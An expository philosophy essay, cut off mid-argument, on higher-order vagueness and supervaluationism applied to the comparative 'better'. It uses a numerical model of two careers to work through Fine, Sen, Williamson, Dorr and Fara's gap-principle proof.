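# Higher-order vagueness and the boundary of the admissible ways of making "better" precise

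## Vague comparisons and the ways of making "better" precise

Higher-order vagueness is vagueness about where vagueness begins and ends. A word is vague when it has borderline cases, to which it neither definitely applies nor definitely fails to apply. For example, some men are plainly bald, some plainly are not, and for others the question has no clear answer, even if we count their hairs. The line between the plainly bald men and the borderline ones seems no easier to find than the line between the bald and everyone else. If so, there are borderline cases of being a borderline case, and perhaps borderline cases of those as well.

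Vagueness is a topic in logic and the philosophy of language, but it also matters in ethics and economics because "better" appears to be vague. People often cannot say which of two careers or policies is better, and learning more about them does not always help. According to supervaluationism, an influential theory of vagueness, there are several admissible ways of making "better" precise, and one thing is definitely better than another only if it is better on all of them. The theory does not need a single sharp line between better and not better, but it does need a set of admissible ways, and which ways belong to that set can seem just as unclear as the original comparison.

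### A choice between two careers

In *Is incommensurability vagueness?*, John Broome (1997) compares a career of travel and adventure with one that offers security and a regular income. He holds the adventurous career fixed and varies the salary of the secure one. The secure career is better if its salary is very high, and the adventurous career is better if that salary is very low. In between, there may be a range of salaries at which neither career seems better than the other.

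In this middle range, the two careers are not equally good. If they were, a slight rise in the secure career's salary would make it the better one, because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. Yet a person who could not choose between the careers before the rise will usually be unable to choose after it.

Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument, a name that comes from Ruth Chang. In its general form, A is neither better nor worse than B, and A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A but still not better than B. Therefore A is not better than B, not worse, and not equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the idea to Leonard Savage, who hinted at it in 1954, and R. Duncan Luce, who published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Both Savage and Luce were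 concerned with preferences, not value. Joseph Raz gave the argument its best-known form in 1986, using the example of a person who could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist.

Philosophers disagree about what the small-improvement argument proves. Raz took it to prove that some pairs of options do not stand in any of the three familiar relations. Chang holds that there is a fourth relation, which she calls "on a par". Others suspect that one option is better but that we cannot find out which. Broome holds that "better" is vague and that these pairs are its borderline cases. As Espinoza contends in *The small improvement argument* (2008), the argument alone cannot show whether Raz or Broome is right, because it does not distinguish the absence of any ranking from vagueness in the words "better", "worse" and "equally good".

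In a later chapter, *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness* (2022), Broome calls two things incommensurate when neither is definitely better and they are not definitely equally good. This definition does not assume any particular explanation. The two careers are incommensurate in this sense at every salary in the middle range.

### Truth on every sharpening

Kit Fine's *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975) is the standard statement of supervaluationism. Fine treats vagueness as a deficiency of meaning and illustrates it with an invented word for numbers. By stipulation, the word applies to every number above 15 and to no number below 13, which leaves 14 undecided. Someone could extend the rule to include 14 or to exclude it without contradicting the original stipulation. On Fine's view, ordinary vague words are like this, except that nobody stipulated their meanings.

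A sharpening, which many authors call a "precisification", is one complete way of making a vague term precise. A sharpening is admissible if it respects what the term already means, and the admissible sharpenings make up the admissible set. Piggins and Salles (2007) point out in *Instances of Indeterminacy* that "old" could reasonably mean 60 and over, or 65 and over, but not ten and over. A sentence is true if it is true on every admissible sharpening, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. If Jim is 64, "Jim is old" is true when "old" means 60 and over and false when it means 65 and over, so it is neither true nor false.

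Fine objects to a simpler alternative to sharpenings, which would give borderline sentences a third truth value, "indefinite", and extend the usual rules for "and" and "or" to cover it. His example is a blob of colour on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "The blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and the blob is red" is false, since nothing can be both, but "The blob is pink and the blob is pink" is indefinite. Both conjunctions join two indefinite sentences, so no rule that uses only the values of the parts can get both right. Fine calls such logical ties between borderline sentences penumbral connections. Sharpenings preserve them, because anyone who moves the boundary of "red" must move the boundary of "pink" with it.

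The same connections hold among comparisons. On every sharpening of "better", if x is better than y then y is not better than x, and if x is better than y and y is better than z then x is better than z. So "The secure career is better than the adventurous one, and the adventurous one is better than the secure one" is false on every sharpening, and therefore simply false, even when each half is borderline.

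The result for "or" is more surprising, because "Jim is old or Jim is not old" is true on each sharpening of "old", and therefore true, although neither half is true. Fine grants that this is counter-intuitive and compares it to ambiguity. Suppose John has gone to the river bank to fish. "John went to the bank" is true in one sense and false in the other, so a listener who does not know which sense the speaker intends cannot accept either the sentence or its denial outright. But the listener can accept "Either John went to the bank or he did not" without asking which bank, because it is true in both senses.

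If every admissible sharpening of "better" ranks every pair, then on each sharpening the secure career is better, the adventurous career is better, or the two are equal. The sentence "one is better, or the other is, or they are equal" is then true on every sharpening and therefore true. It can be true even if none of its three parts is, because different parts may hold on different sharpenings. The sentence's truth depends on the assumption that every sharpening ranks the two careers. Broome allows that a sharpening of a vague comparative might itself leave some pairs unranked, and if some admissible sharpening did so for the careers, the three-part sentence would not be true of them.

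To express what is definite, Fine adds an operator D, read "it is definitely the case that". D(A) is true when A is true on every admissible sharpening, and a case is borderline when neither D(A) nor D(not A) is true. Varzi (2007), in *Supervaluationism and Its Logics*, compares D to the necessity operator, which requires truth in every possible world just as D requires truth on every admissible sharpening. More generally, D(A) is true on a given sharpening when A is true on all the sharpenings accessible from it, and logicians can vary which sharpenings are accessible from which. In the simplest case, each admissible sharpening is accessible from all the others.

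Two features of D often cause confusion. First, "not definitely better" is weaker than "definitely not better", because it requires only that the thing fail to be better on at least one admissible sharpening, rather than on all of them. Second, D(A) follows from A, since a sentence counts as true only if it is true on every sharpening, but the conditional "if A, then definitely A" is not true in borderline cases. On a sharpening where the secure career is better, the first half of that conditional is true and the second half is false.

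### The careers in numbers

A small model makes all of this easier to check. Let a career have two scores, one for income and one for adventure, and let w be the weight on income, so that the weight on adventure is 1 − w. The adventurous career, S, has an income score of 2 and an adventure score of 8. The secure careers form a series C(t), each with an adventure score of 3 and an income score of t, where t can be any number. For a given w, the overall values are:

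- S: 2w + 8(1 − w)
- C(t): tw + 3(1 − w)

C(t) is better than S when its total is higher, which after rearranging means

t > 2 + 5(1 − w)/w.

In the formula, (1 − w)/w is the number of income points needed to make up for one point of adventure. S is ahead by 5 points of adventure, so the secure career's income score must exceed S's score of 2 by five times that number. If w is 0.5, one point of income makes up for one of adventure and the threshold is 7. If w is 0.4, it takes one and a half points and the threshold is 9.5. If w is 0.6, it takes two thirds of a point and the threshold is about 5.33.

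Each value of w gives "better career" a complete and precise meaning, so each is a sharpening. Assume that the admissible sharpenings are those with w from 0.4 to 0.6. A weight of 0.05 would be like making "old" start at age ten, because someone who used it would no longer be talking about what makes a career good, as most people understand it. The overall scores at three admissible weights are as follows.

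| Career | w = 0.4 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.6 | Compared with S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 5.6 | 5.0 | 4.4 | |
| C(5) | 3.8 | 4.0 | 4.2 | definitely worse |
| C(6) | 4.2 | 4.5 | 4.8 | incommensurate |
| C(7) | 4.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 | incommensurate |
| C(9) | 5.4 | 6.0 | 6.6 | incommensurate |
| C(10) | 5.8 | 6.5 | 7.2 | definitely better |

The secure career is definitely better than S when t is above 9.5 and definitely worse when t is below about 5.33. For all values of t in between, it is incommensurate with S. It is also incommensurate at the two end points, where the careers tie on one admissible weight but not on the others.

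C(7) illustrates the three-part sentence. S is better on weights below 0.5, C(7) is better on weights above 0.5, and they are equal at exactly 0.5. On every admissible weight, one of these three relations holds, so it is definite that one of them holds. But none of the three definitely holds, because no single relation holds on all the admissible weights.

The model also reproduces the small-improvement case. Raising the income score from 7 to 7.5 makes the career better on every weight, so C(7.5) is definitely better than C(7). But C(7.5) is still not definitely better than S, because at a weight of 0.4 it scores 4.8 and S scores 5.6. So the supervaluationist can agree with everything the hesitant chooser feels, but not with the argument as usually stated. Its premises are that C(7) is neither better nor worse than S and that C(7.5) is not better than S, and no admissible weight makes both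 true. At any weight other than 0.5, one of C(7) and S is better than the other, and at 0.5, C(7.5) is better than S. It is true only that C(7) is neither definitely better nor definitely worse than S, and that C(7.5) is not definitely better than S. These weaker claims imply only that C(7) and S are not definitely equal. On this diagnosis, the argument persuades because people mistake "not definitely better" for "not better".

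A similar point applies to the salary at which the secure career overtakes S. Every admissible weight gives exactly one threshold, so it is true that there is a single threshold, but no particular salary is the threshold on every admissible weight. Fine treats the ancient paradox of the bald man in the same way. On his account, it is true that some number of hairs separates the bald from the rest, but this doesn't make "bald" precise, because the number differs between sharpenings.

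The model is deliberately simple. Real careers have more than two aspects, and there is no reason to expect a fixed rate of exchange between them. A comparison can also be vague without involving several things to weigh. Broome's example is "redder than", which presumably involves only one quality, yet it may be indefinite whether a reddish purple patch is redder than a reddish orange one. But competing considerations of uncertain weight are a very common source of vagueness, and the one economists had already learned to handle.

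### Sen's range of weights

The economist Amartya Sen arrived at the same structure by a different route in his Tanner Lectures, *The Standard of Living* (1985). He begins with what he calls the dominance partial ordering, which ranks one way of life above another if the first has more of some valuable thing and no less of any other. The ordering is partial because it doesn't rank pairs in which each option has more of something than the other. Applied to the careers, dominance ranks S above C(t) when t is 2 or less, and gives no ranking for any higher salary. Sen says that going further requires considering the relative importance of the different things.

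Dealing with it does not require a single exact weight. Piggins and Salles describe work from 1992 in which Sen considers a person's functionings, such as being healthy or being able to read, and proposes a range of weights for trading one off against another. One state ranks above another when it does so on every weight in the range. Piggins and Salles draw this as a fan of straight lines through the person's present state, one line for each weight. States above all the lines are better, states below all of them are worse, and those between the lines are indeterminate. With income and adventure on the axes and S as the present state, their diagram represents the example above. If the weights range from 0.4 to 0.6, C(10) ranks above S, C(5) ranks below it, and C(7) is not ranked against S.

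The width of the range determines how many pairs the ordering ranks. If every weight strictly between 0 and 1 is allowed, the result is the dominance ordering again, and S beats only those secure careers with income scores of 2 or less. If only one weight is allowed, every pair is ranked.

Sen had used the idea much earlier for comparisons between people. Economists had tended to assume that one person's welfare is either fully comparable with another's or not comparable at all, and Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, addressed the cases in between. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice* (1999), Sen remarks that we can accept that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost, without being able to put everyone's welfare on one exact scale. As in the careers example, suppose that a unit of one person's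 welfare may count for anything between half and twice a unit of another's. A policy that gives the second person 10 units and takes 1 from the first is better on every admissible rate. If the second person gains 3 and the first loses 2, the policy is better on some rates and worse on others, so it cannot be ranked against leaving things as they are. Economists are still extending the approach. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, apply partial orderings to questions such as climate policy and pandemic response, where people disagree about how much inequality matters.

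Sen and the supervaluationists differ only on the pairs that remain unranked. In a 2016 lecture, *Reason and Justice*, Sen says that when neither x nor y ranks above the other, the statement "x is better than y" is incorrect. A supervaluationist would say that it is neither true nor false. Piggins and Salles think that Sen would need only a small change to become a supervaluationist. He would have to say that one thing is truly *not* better than another only when no weight makes it better. In Broome's terms, Sen's unranked pairs have hard incommensurateness, where it is definite that neither is better and that they are not equal, while the supervaluationist's have the soft kind, where it is only vague which relation holds. Despite this difference, a range of weights and a set of admissible sharpenings give exactly the same answers about when one thing is better than another.

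In the careers example, whether one career is definitely better than the other depends only on the end points of the range of weights, 0.4 and 0.6. The lead of C(t) over S is w(t + 3) − 5, which increases with w, so if C(t) wins at 0.4 it wins at every higher weight, and if it loses at 0.6 it loses at every lower one. If the lower end point were 0.39, C(9.7) would no longer be definitely better than S, although neither career would have changed.

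Sen describes partial comparability as a matter of "precisely articulating the exact extent of inexactness", but the mathematics requires an exact extent without supplying one. Fine's formal theory takes admissible sharpening as primitive, so it contains no rule for deciding which sharpenings are admissible. Varzi calls that question notoriously difficult, in practice as well as in principle. For some purposes, the answer may be easy. If the weights are those that the members of a committee actually favour, the range runs from the lowest to the highest of them, and anyone can find it by asking the members. But when the range is supposed to come from the meaning of "better" itself, it cannot be found this way, and it is unclear what would make 0.4 an admissible weight on income but not 0.39.

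## Why the set of admissible sharpenings has no clear boundary

In the careers example, the admissible weights on income ran from 0.4 to 0.6. Trying to find the correct end points raises the same problems as trying to find the exact salary at which the secure career becomes better.

### The first inadmissible weight

Suppose we lower a weight from 0.5, which is admissible, to 0.05, which is not, in steps of a thousandth. If every weight is either admissible or inadmissible, one of the 450 steps must lead from an admissible weight to an inadmissible one. But people who know the language and the careers well cannot say which step it is. They hesitate over a range of weights, and learning more about the careers does not help. No single step looks large enough to separate a reasonable view about income from a misuse of the word "better". These are also the reasons for doubting that "better" has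 a sharp boundary.

Bolton (2018), in *Higher-Order Vagueness*, uses heaps of sand to illustrate the problem. A theorist may say that some collections of sand are neither determinately heaps nor determinately not heaps, so no single grain turns a non-heap into a heap. An opponent can then ask whether a single grain turns a determinate heap into something that is not determinately a heap. Such a grain is as hard to believe in as one that turns a non-heap into a heap. If the theorist adds another class of cases at this new border, the opponent can ask the same question about the edge of that class.

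Fine gives a more general reason to expect higher-order vagueness. "Borderline case of baldness" describes some men and not others, and it would be odd if this description had no borderline cases of its own. Fine believes that most vague words in natural languages, and perhaps all of them, have higher-order vagueness to different degrees. "Red", for example, has more ordinary vagueness, and "few" has more higher-order vagueness. The invented number word from the previous section is different because its stipulation fixes exactly which numbers are borderline, and nobody has made such a stipulation for "better".

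The earlier formula simplifies to say that the secure career, C(t), is better than S when its income score, t, is greater than 5/w − 3. Suppose it is unclear where between 0.38 and 0.42 the lowest admissible weight lies. If it is 0.42, C(t) is definitely better than S when t is above 8.9. If it is 0.38, t must be above 10.2. The line for "definitely better" may therefore fall anywhere from 8.9 to 10.2. C(9.2) is a borderline case of being definitely better than S. It is better on every weight above about 0.41, so it is definitely better if the admissible weights begin at 0.42 but not if they begin at 0.40.

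Some philosophers reject the case for higher-order vagueness. Losing one hair cannot make a man bald, but *Eliminability of HOV* points out that it does not follow that losing one hair cannot make him *definitely* bald. This is logically correct, so the argument about weights needs support independent of the argument about salaries. Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, goes further and holds that higher-order vagueness is an illusion, which philosophers mistake for a basic fact because they misunderstand ordinary vagueness. Supervaluationists, however, have a particular reason to worry about higher-order vagueness, because their theory relies on the meaning of "better" to fix the set of admissible sharpenings.

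### Sharpenings that disagree about what is admissible

A supervaluationist can treat "admissible" like any other vague word. A complete sharpening settles every vague word in the language, so each one settles in its own way which sharpenings are admissible. This gives a meaning to the accessibility relation that D depends on. One sharpening is accessible from another, or admissible from it, when the first is admissible according to the second.

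Fine builds such a model in layers. For the careers, the first layer is a single weight, say 0.5. The second is a range of weights that contains it, say 0.4 to 0.6. The third is a set of ranges that contains that range, for example all ranges that end at 0.6 and begin between 0.38 and 0.42. A fourth would be a set of such sets, and so on for as many orders of vagueness as the language has. Fine calls the whole sequence a boundary. A second boundary is admissible from the first if its weight belongs to the first one's range, its range belongs to the first one's set of ranges, and so on up the layers.

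Every boundary is admissible from itself, because each layer contains the one below it. This guarantees that whatever is definitely true is true. But if a second boundary is admissible from a first, and a third from the second, the third need not be admissible from the first. For example, the boundary just described has weight 0.5 and range 0.4 to 0.6. A boundary with weight 0.4 and range 0.38 to 0.6 is admissible from it. A weight of 0.38 is admissible from that second boundary but lies outside the first boundary's range.

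Because of this gap, a career can be definitely better without being definitely definitely better. C(10) beats S at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6, so it is definitely better on the first boundary. It is not definitely better on the second boundary, which admits a weight of 0.38, where C(10) narrowly loses. Since the second boundary is admissible from the first, C(10) is not definitely definitely better on the first.

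### When "definitely" implies "definitely definitely"

Logicians call a relation transitive if it carries over from one step to the next. Here that would mean that whatever is admissible from an admissible sharpening is admissible too. If admissibility is transitive, "definitely A" implies "definitely definitely A". The proof is short:

1. Suppose that "definitely A" is true on a sharpening w. Then A is true on every sharpening admissible from w.
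2. Take any sharpening v admissible from w, and any sharpening u admissible from v. By transitivity, u is admissible from w, so A is true on u.
3. Since u could be any sharpening admissible from v, "definitely A" is true on v.
4. Since v could be any sharpening admissible from w, "definitely definitely A" is true on w.

Bobzien argues in *If it's clear, then it's clear that it's clear, or is it?* that this principle would not abolish higher-order vagueness, although many philosophers have concluded that it would. A small example confirms Bobzien's claim. Suppose there are only two sharpenings, with weights of 0.5 and 0.4. Both are admissible from 0.5, but only 0.4 is admissible from 0.4. This relation is transitive. C(8) is better than S at 0.5 and worse at 0.4, so at 0.5 it is borderline whether C(8) is better. At 0.4, C(8) is definitely not better, so it is not a borderline case. Since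 both sharpenings are admissible from 0.5 and C(8) is borderline at only one of them, C(8) is a borderline case of a borderline case at 0.5.

Second-order vagueness disappears completely only if admissibility is also symmetric, meaning that w is admissible from v whenever v is admissible from w. Sharpenings then fall into separate groups whose members are all admissible from one another. The members of a group agree about what is definite, so whether something is definite is never itself borderline. This is the simple model of the previous section, with its fixed range of 0.4 to 0.6. Transitivity alone rules out only a career that is definitely better but not definitely definitely better.

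Bobzien thinks that intuition supports two notions of clarity. On the first, self-revealing clarity, a case with any trace of unclarity is not a clear case, so if it is unclear whether a man is clearly bald, he is not clearly bald. On the second, concealable clarity, he may be clearly bald even though this is not clear. Bobzien compares him to someone who could well be in the bedroom even though it is unclear whether she is there or in the bathroom.

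If clarity is self-revealing, then C(9.2) is not definitely better than S whenever it is unclear whether it is definitely better. This is awkward for a theorist who wanted to leave the question open, because calling it unclear commits them to answering "no".

In *Intransitivity and Vagueness*, Halpern (2018) defends a logic in which "definitely" implies "definitely definitely". The usual reason for denying transitivity is that small differences add up. One grain of sugar makes no detectable difference to a cup of coffee, but a thousand grains do. Halpern imagines a robot with a coarse, slightly unreliable sweetness sensor, which reports two cups as equally sweet when its readings differ by at most one unit. Its reports are intransitive, although the underlying readings are ordered. In Halpern's logic, something is definitely so when the objective facts settle it, whatever the speaker's perceptions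 and cut-off points. This restores transitivity, but it gives each speaker exact cut-offs and assumes an exact set of states for "definitely" to range over, so it doesn't help someone who doubts that such a set exists.

### A fixed margin around each weight

Transitivity fails if a weight v is admissible from w whenever the two differ by no more than 0.1. This is a version of the fixed-margin models that Timothy Williamson uses to describe the logic of clarity. Williamson is the leading defender of epistemicism, the theory that vague words have sharp boundaries which we cannot know. On his view, a slight, unnoticed shift in usage would have moved the boundary of "bald" a little, so we can know that a man is bald only if he would still count as bald after any such shift. The margin represents the size of these shifts. The following calculations use 0.1 only to illustrate how such models work.

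Relative to a weight of 0.5, the admissible weights run from 0.4 to 0.6, as before. But relative to 0.4, they extend down to 0.3, so 0.3 can be reached from 0.5 in two steps. A secure career is definitely definitely better only if it is better on every weight that can be reached in two steps, and each further "definitely" adds another step.

| Claim about C(t), made at w = 0.5 | Lowest weight it must win on | Income score must exceed |
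|---|---|---|
| better | 0.5 | 7 |
| D better | 0.4 | 9.5 |
| DD better | 0.3 | 13.7 |
| DDD better | 0.2 | 22 |
| DDDD better | 0.1 | 47 |
| DDDDD better | 0 | no score is enough |

At the fifth order, the range of weights includes 0, at which income counts for nothing. S then wins on adventure, by 8 to 3, however large the other salary is. The range also reaches 1, at which adventure counts for nothing. So the only careers definitely better than S at all orders are those with both more income and more adventure. This is nearly the same as Sen's dominance ordering, so weighing income against adventure has achieved almost nothing. A smaller margin only delays this result. With a margin of 0.01, it takes fifty steps instead of five.

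The trouble comes from combining a fixed step with a limited range. Delia Graff Fara used a related combination, an endless hierarchy of orders and a finite series of cases, to prove that vagueness cannot continue at every order.

Another way to measure higher-order vagueness, besides tracking lines that keep moving, is to study the borderline region, then the borderline region of that region, and so on. Mahoozi and Mormann (2016) do this in *Not Much Higher-Order Vagueness in Williamson's 'logic of clarity'*. They prove that in fixed-margin models the result depends on how the borderline region is defined. Higher-order vagueness collapses to second-order vagueness on one definition, but on another it does not, and the successive regions behave erratically.

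### Williamson's result about the orders of vagueness

Williamson's 1999 paper *On the Structure of Higher-Order Vagueness* shows that, under a natural assumption, if "definitely better" has borderline cases, then "definitely definitely better" has them too. Mahtani (2008) sets out the reasoning line by line in *Can Vagueness Cut Out At Any Order?*

Williamson first defines the orders of vagueness for a sentence A, such as "C(10) is better than S". The first-order group contains every sentence that can be built from A using "not", "and" and "or". The second-order group contains every sentence that can be built in the same way from the members of the first group with "definitely" in front of each. It includes "definitely A", "definitely not A" and "it is borderline whether A". Each later group is built from the one before it in the same way. A is precise at a given order if every sentence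 in that order's group is precise, which in these models means that it is true on all the sharpenings or false on all of them. Otherwise, A is vague at that order. A sentence that is precise at one order is also precise at every higher order.

The assumption is that admissibility is symmetric. It yields a principle known as B:

if A, then D not D not A.

If A is true, then it is definitely not the case that A is definitely false. Suppose A is true on w, and take any sharpening v admissible from w. By symmetry, w is admissible from v. Since A is true on w, A is not definitely false on v.

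From B, Williamson derives an equivalence between a claim with one "definitely" and a claim with three:

1. Applied to DA, B gives: if DA, then D not D not DA.
2. Applied to "not A", B gives: if not A, then D not DA. Turned around, this becomes: if not D not DA, then A.
3. Step 2 holds on every sharpening, so we can put "definitely" in front of both halves: if D not D not DA, then DA.

Steps 1 and 3 show that DA and "D not D not DA" are true on exactly the same sharpenings. We can check this in the fixed-margin model, where the margin is 0.1. "C(10) is better than S" is true on weights above about 0.385, so "C(10) is definitely better" is true above about 0.485. "C(10) is definitely not definitely better" is true at about 0.385 and below, so its negation is true above about 0.385. Putting another "definitely" in front of that negation gives a sentence that is true above about 0.485, just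 as "C(10) is definitely better" is.

If A has second-order vagueness, some claim of the form "definitely B" is vague. The equivalent claim with three occurrences of "definitely" must then also be vague, and it belongs to a group two orders higher. That claim also begins with "definitely", so the same reasoning applies again, without end. Every sentence is therefore precise, vague at the first order only, or vague at all orders.

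Anyone who accepts both symmetry and the 0.38 to 0.42 example must also accept that the admissible set has an unclear boundary, that the region of unclarity has an unclear boundary too, and that no later layer is precise. The table above does not contradict this. Five occurrences of "definitely" in a row make the claim false of every C(t) at a weight of 0.5, but claims that mix "definitely" with "not" are still vague.

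Williamson left open whether admissibility is symmetric. Symmetry seemed the natural assumption, because if usage could easily shift one way, it could presumably shift back. He found no good reason to give it up.

### Margins of different widths

Mahtani offers such a reason. On Williamson's account, a claim is definitely true if it is true on every interpretation sufficiently similar to the correct one. Since "sufficiently similar" is vague, "definitely" is vague too, and it can be stricter on some sharpenings than on others. Many sharpenings are admissible relative to one on which "definitely" is strict, and few are admissible relative to one on which it is lenient. The lenient sharpening may therefore be admissible relative to the strict one, but not the other way round.

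Mahtani's analogy is with two people who live five miles apart. One counts anyone within ten miles as living nearby, and the other counts only people within one mile. The first would agree that she lives near the second, but the second would not agree that she lives near the first. Their answers differ only because their standards do, since the distance is the same in both directions.

Mahtani addresses the argument to epistemicists and adds only that supervaluationists may be able to reply in the same way if "definitely" is vague on their theory. It is hard to see how they could deny that it is vague, because they define "definitely" through admissible sharpenings, and the problem arose from the vagueness of "admissible".

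In the careers example, let the margin for a weight w below 0.5 be (w − 0.3)/2, which is half the distance from w down to 0.3. For a weight above 0.5, let it be half the distance up to 0.7. The idea is that a person who already gives income an unusually low weight will not tolerate going much lower. At 0.5 the margin is 0.1, so the range is 0.4 to 0.6, as before. At 0.4 the margin is 0.05, so the range is 0.35 to 0.45. So 0.4 is admissible from 0.5, even though 0.5 is not admissible from 0.4.

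Principle B fails in this model. At a weight of 0.5, C(8) is better than S. At 0.4, C(8) is definitely not better, because it loses to S at every weight from 0.35 to 0.45. So at 0.5, C(8) is better, but it is not definitely false that C(8) is definitely not better. Williamson's argument therefore does not apply.

Without that argument, vagueness might stop at some order above the first, but Mahtani does not show that it ever does. Dorr's *How vagueness could cut out at any order* gives models in which it does. In the main one, the sharpenings are the numbers strictly between 1 and 2, and the margin at each number x is x/3. Let p be true on all numbers below 4/3, and let q be true on all numbers below 16/9. Then p is not definitely true or definitely false at any number in the model, so it is vague at the first order but precise at the second. "Definitely q" is true on exactly the numbers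 where p is true, and q is never definitely false, so q is vague at the first and second orders and precise from the third onward. Dorr continues the sequence so that, for every positive whole number n, some sentence is vague up to order n and precise after that.

These models are sensitive to small changes. If the numbers 1 and 2 are included as sharpenings, no sentence's vagueness stops at any order above the first. Other versions are more robust, including some with many dimensions and some whose margins vary less regularly. But Dorr doubts that any of the models is realistic, partly because they leave out sharpenings with extremely strict or lenient interpretations of "definitely". The models show that it is logically possible for second-order vagueness not to continue for ever, but they do not give an example of an English word whose vagueness stops.

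### Definite at every order

A single "definitely" leaves borderline cases, so a theorist might use a stronger notion. A claim is definite at every order if it is true, definitely true, definitely definitely true, and so on without end. If the claim that a career is better than S met this standard, no doubt about which sharpenings are admissible would make it uncertain.

Dorr (2008), in *Iterating Definiteness*, shows that if a claim is definite at every order, then it is definitely true that it is definite at every order. A claim A meets this standard when everything on the endless list A, DA, DDA, and so on is true, where D means "definitely". Each item on the list is followed by the same item with "definitely" in front. So if everything on the list is true, each item is definitely true, and therefore the whole list is definitely true.

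Suppose it is borderline whether a man is bald at every order. Then he is not bald at every order, since if he were, he would definitely be bald at every order, and the case would not be borderline. Someone who is asked whether he is bald at every order and replies "It's a borderline case" is therefore committed to answering "No". Self-revealing clarity produced the same awkwardness for C(9.2), but here the theorist cannot escape it by moving up an order.

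Dorr adds that this does not yet make the boundary sharp. The boundary is sharp only if whatever falls short of the standard also definitely falls short of it. Symmetry would guarantee this, but so would the weaker condition that a chain of steps leads back to the original sharpening from every sharpening that can be reached from it. Both of the careers models meet this weaker condition, since enough steps lead from any weight in the range to any other. In both models, therefore, "definitely better at every order" is perfectly precise.

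With the fixed margin, the precise line falls at dominance, and no sacrifice of adventure for income passes the test. Dorr defends an even more extreme conclusion, that *no* sentence is definite at every order. The first version of the argument begins with a possible world in which people use the words of a sentence so differently that it is not definitely true. A long series of tiny changes connects that world to the actual one. Dorr assumes that if a sentence is definitely definitely true in one world, it is at least definitely true in the worlds next to it. Since the sentence is not definitely true in the first world, it is not definitely definitely true in the second. Each later world adds another "definitely" to the claim that fails, so in the actual world the claim fails for some long string of them. Even "a career with more of everything is better" would not be definite at every order,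 because people could have used "better" to mean something else.

Dorr concedes that this first version of the argument is fairly easy to resist, and goes on to refine it. The first version's assumptions resemble those of the fixed-margin model. The same minimum distance must apply to every world in the series, and people in each world must use "definitely" at least as strictly as we do. The argument fails if the standard for "definitely" relaxes along the series, as it does with the shrinking margins.

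But if the margins shrink, a sharp boundary returns at their limit. Starting from 0.5, the lowest weights that count are 0.4, 0.35, 0.325, 0.3125 and so on, each halving the remaining distance to 0.3. The income scores needed are about 9.5, 11.3, 12.4 and 13.0, and they converge on 13⅔. Any C(t) with a score of at least 13⅔ is definitely better than S at every order, and any with a lower score eventually fails. C(13.6) passes at the first seven orders and fails at the eighth, while C(13.7) never fails. These two careers differ by only a tenth of a point of income, and the line falls between them only because the formula for the margin contains the number 0.3. A theorist who could not explain why 0.4 was the lowest admissible weight would now have to explain why the weights converge on 0.3.

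## Proofs that vagueness cannot continue at every order, and the repairs

The limit of 0.3 comes from one formula, so a theorist might drop the formula and say only that there is no sharp line at any order. On this view, no sharp line separates the better careers from the rest, none separates the definitely better careers from the rest, and so on. In 2003 Delia Graff Fara proved that, given one plausible rule about "definitely", a supervaluationist cannot consistently say this about a finite series of cases. Some logicians have responded by giving up the rule, and others by declining to assert that every order lacks a sharp line. Elia Zardini later found a proof that does not use the rule, and Kit Fine proved a more general result about what any theory of vagueness can rule out.

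### Gap principles

Four secure careers, with income scores of 14, 10, 7 and 4, are enough to show how the proof works, though a realistic series would have much smaller steps. The first, C(14), is better than the adventurous career, S, but the last, C(4), is not.

Supervaluationists explain why we cannot find a boundary in such a series by saying that borderline cases lie between the careers that are definitely better and those that are definitely not better. If so, a career that is definitely better never comes just before one that is definitely not better. Fara calls claims of this kind gap principles. If x′ is the next career down from x, the gap principle for "better" is:

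if D(x is better), then not D(x′ is not better).

It is hard to deny this principle and still believe in borderline cases. Suppose C(10) were definitely better than S and C(7) definitely not better. Any career that pays more than C(10) would also be definitely better, and any that pays less than C(7) would also be definitely not better. That covers the whole series, so no career would be borderline.

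We are just as unable to find a line between the definitely better careers and the others. If the explanation is the same, there must also be a gap principle for "definitely better":

if DD(x is better), then not D(not D(x′ is better)).

With Dⁿ standing for n occurrences of "definitely", the general form is:

if DDⁿ(x is better), then not D(not Dⁿ(x′ is better)).

Someone who believes there is no sharp line at any order has to accept this for every n. The simple model, with a fixed range of weights from 0.4 to 0.6, satisfies the gap principle for "better", because C(7) is borderline. But it violates the principle for "definitely better", because C(10) is definitely definitely better and C(7) is definitely not definitely better, which puts a sharp line between them.

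### Fara's proof with four careers

Fara's proof also uses a rule called D-introduction, which lets us infer "definitely A" from A. Supervaluationists seem committed to this rule, because they equate truth with truth on every admissible sharpening.

We may apply the rule only to sentences we assert, not to suppositions. Otherwise we could suppose that C(7) is better, infer that it is definitely better, and conclude that if C(7) is better then it is definitely better. The same reasoning would show that if C(7) is not better then it is definitely not better, which would leave no borderline cases. As Bolton recounts, Heck proposed this restriction in reply to an earlier argument of Wright's, and Fara's proof satisfies it.

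Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara’s argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, sets out the proof for a series of men of decreasing height. Here it is for the four careers, with B(14) short for "C(14) is better than S":

1. B(14). This is a premise.
2. Not B(4). This is also a premise.
3. D not B(4), from line 2 by D-introduction.
4. Not DB(7), from line 3. By the gap principle for "better", if C(7) were definitely better, C(4) would not be definitely not better.
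5. D not DB(7), from line 4 by D-introduction.
6. Not DDB(10), from line 5 and the gap principle for "definitely better".
7. D not DDB(10), from line 6 by D-introduction.
8. Not DDDB(14), from line 7 and the gap principle for "definitely definitely better".
9. DDDB(14), from line 1 by three uses of D-introduction.

Lines 8 and 9 contradict each other. Each use of a gap principle moves up the series by one career and adds one "definitely", so m − 1 gap principles are enough to produce a contradiction in a series of m cases. Fara illustrates this with a person who holds the first case in the left hand and the last case in the right. To show that there is no sharp line at a given order, the person must move the right hand to a case nearer the left. With four careers, the gap principles require three of these moves, but only two careers lie between the hands at the start.

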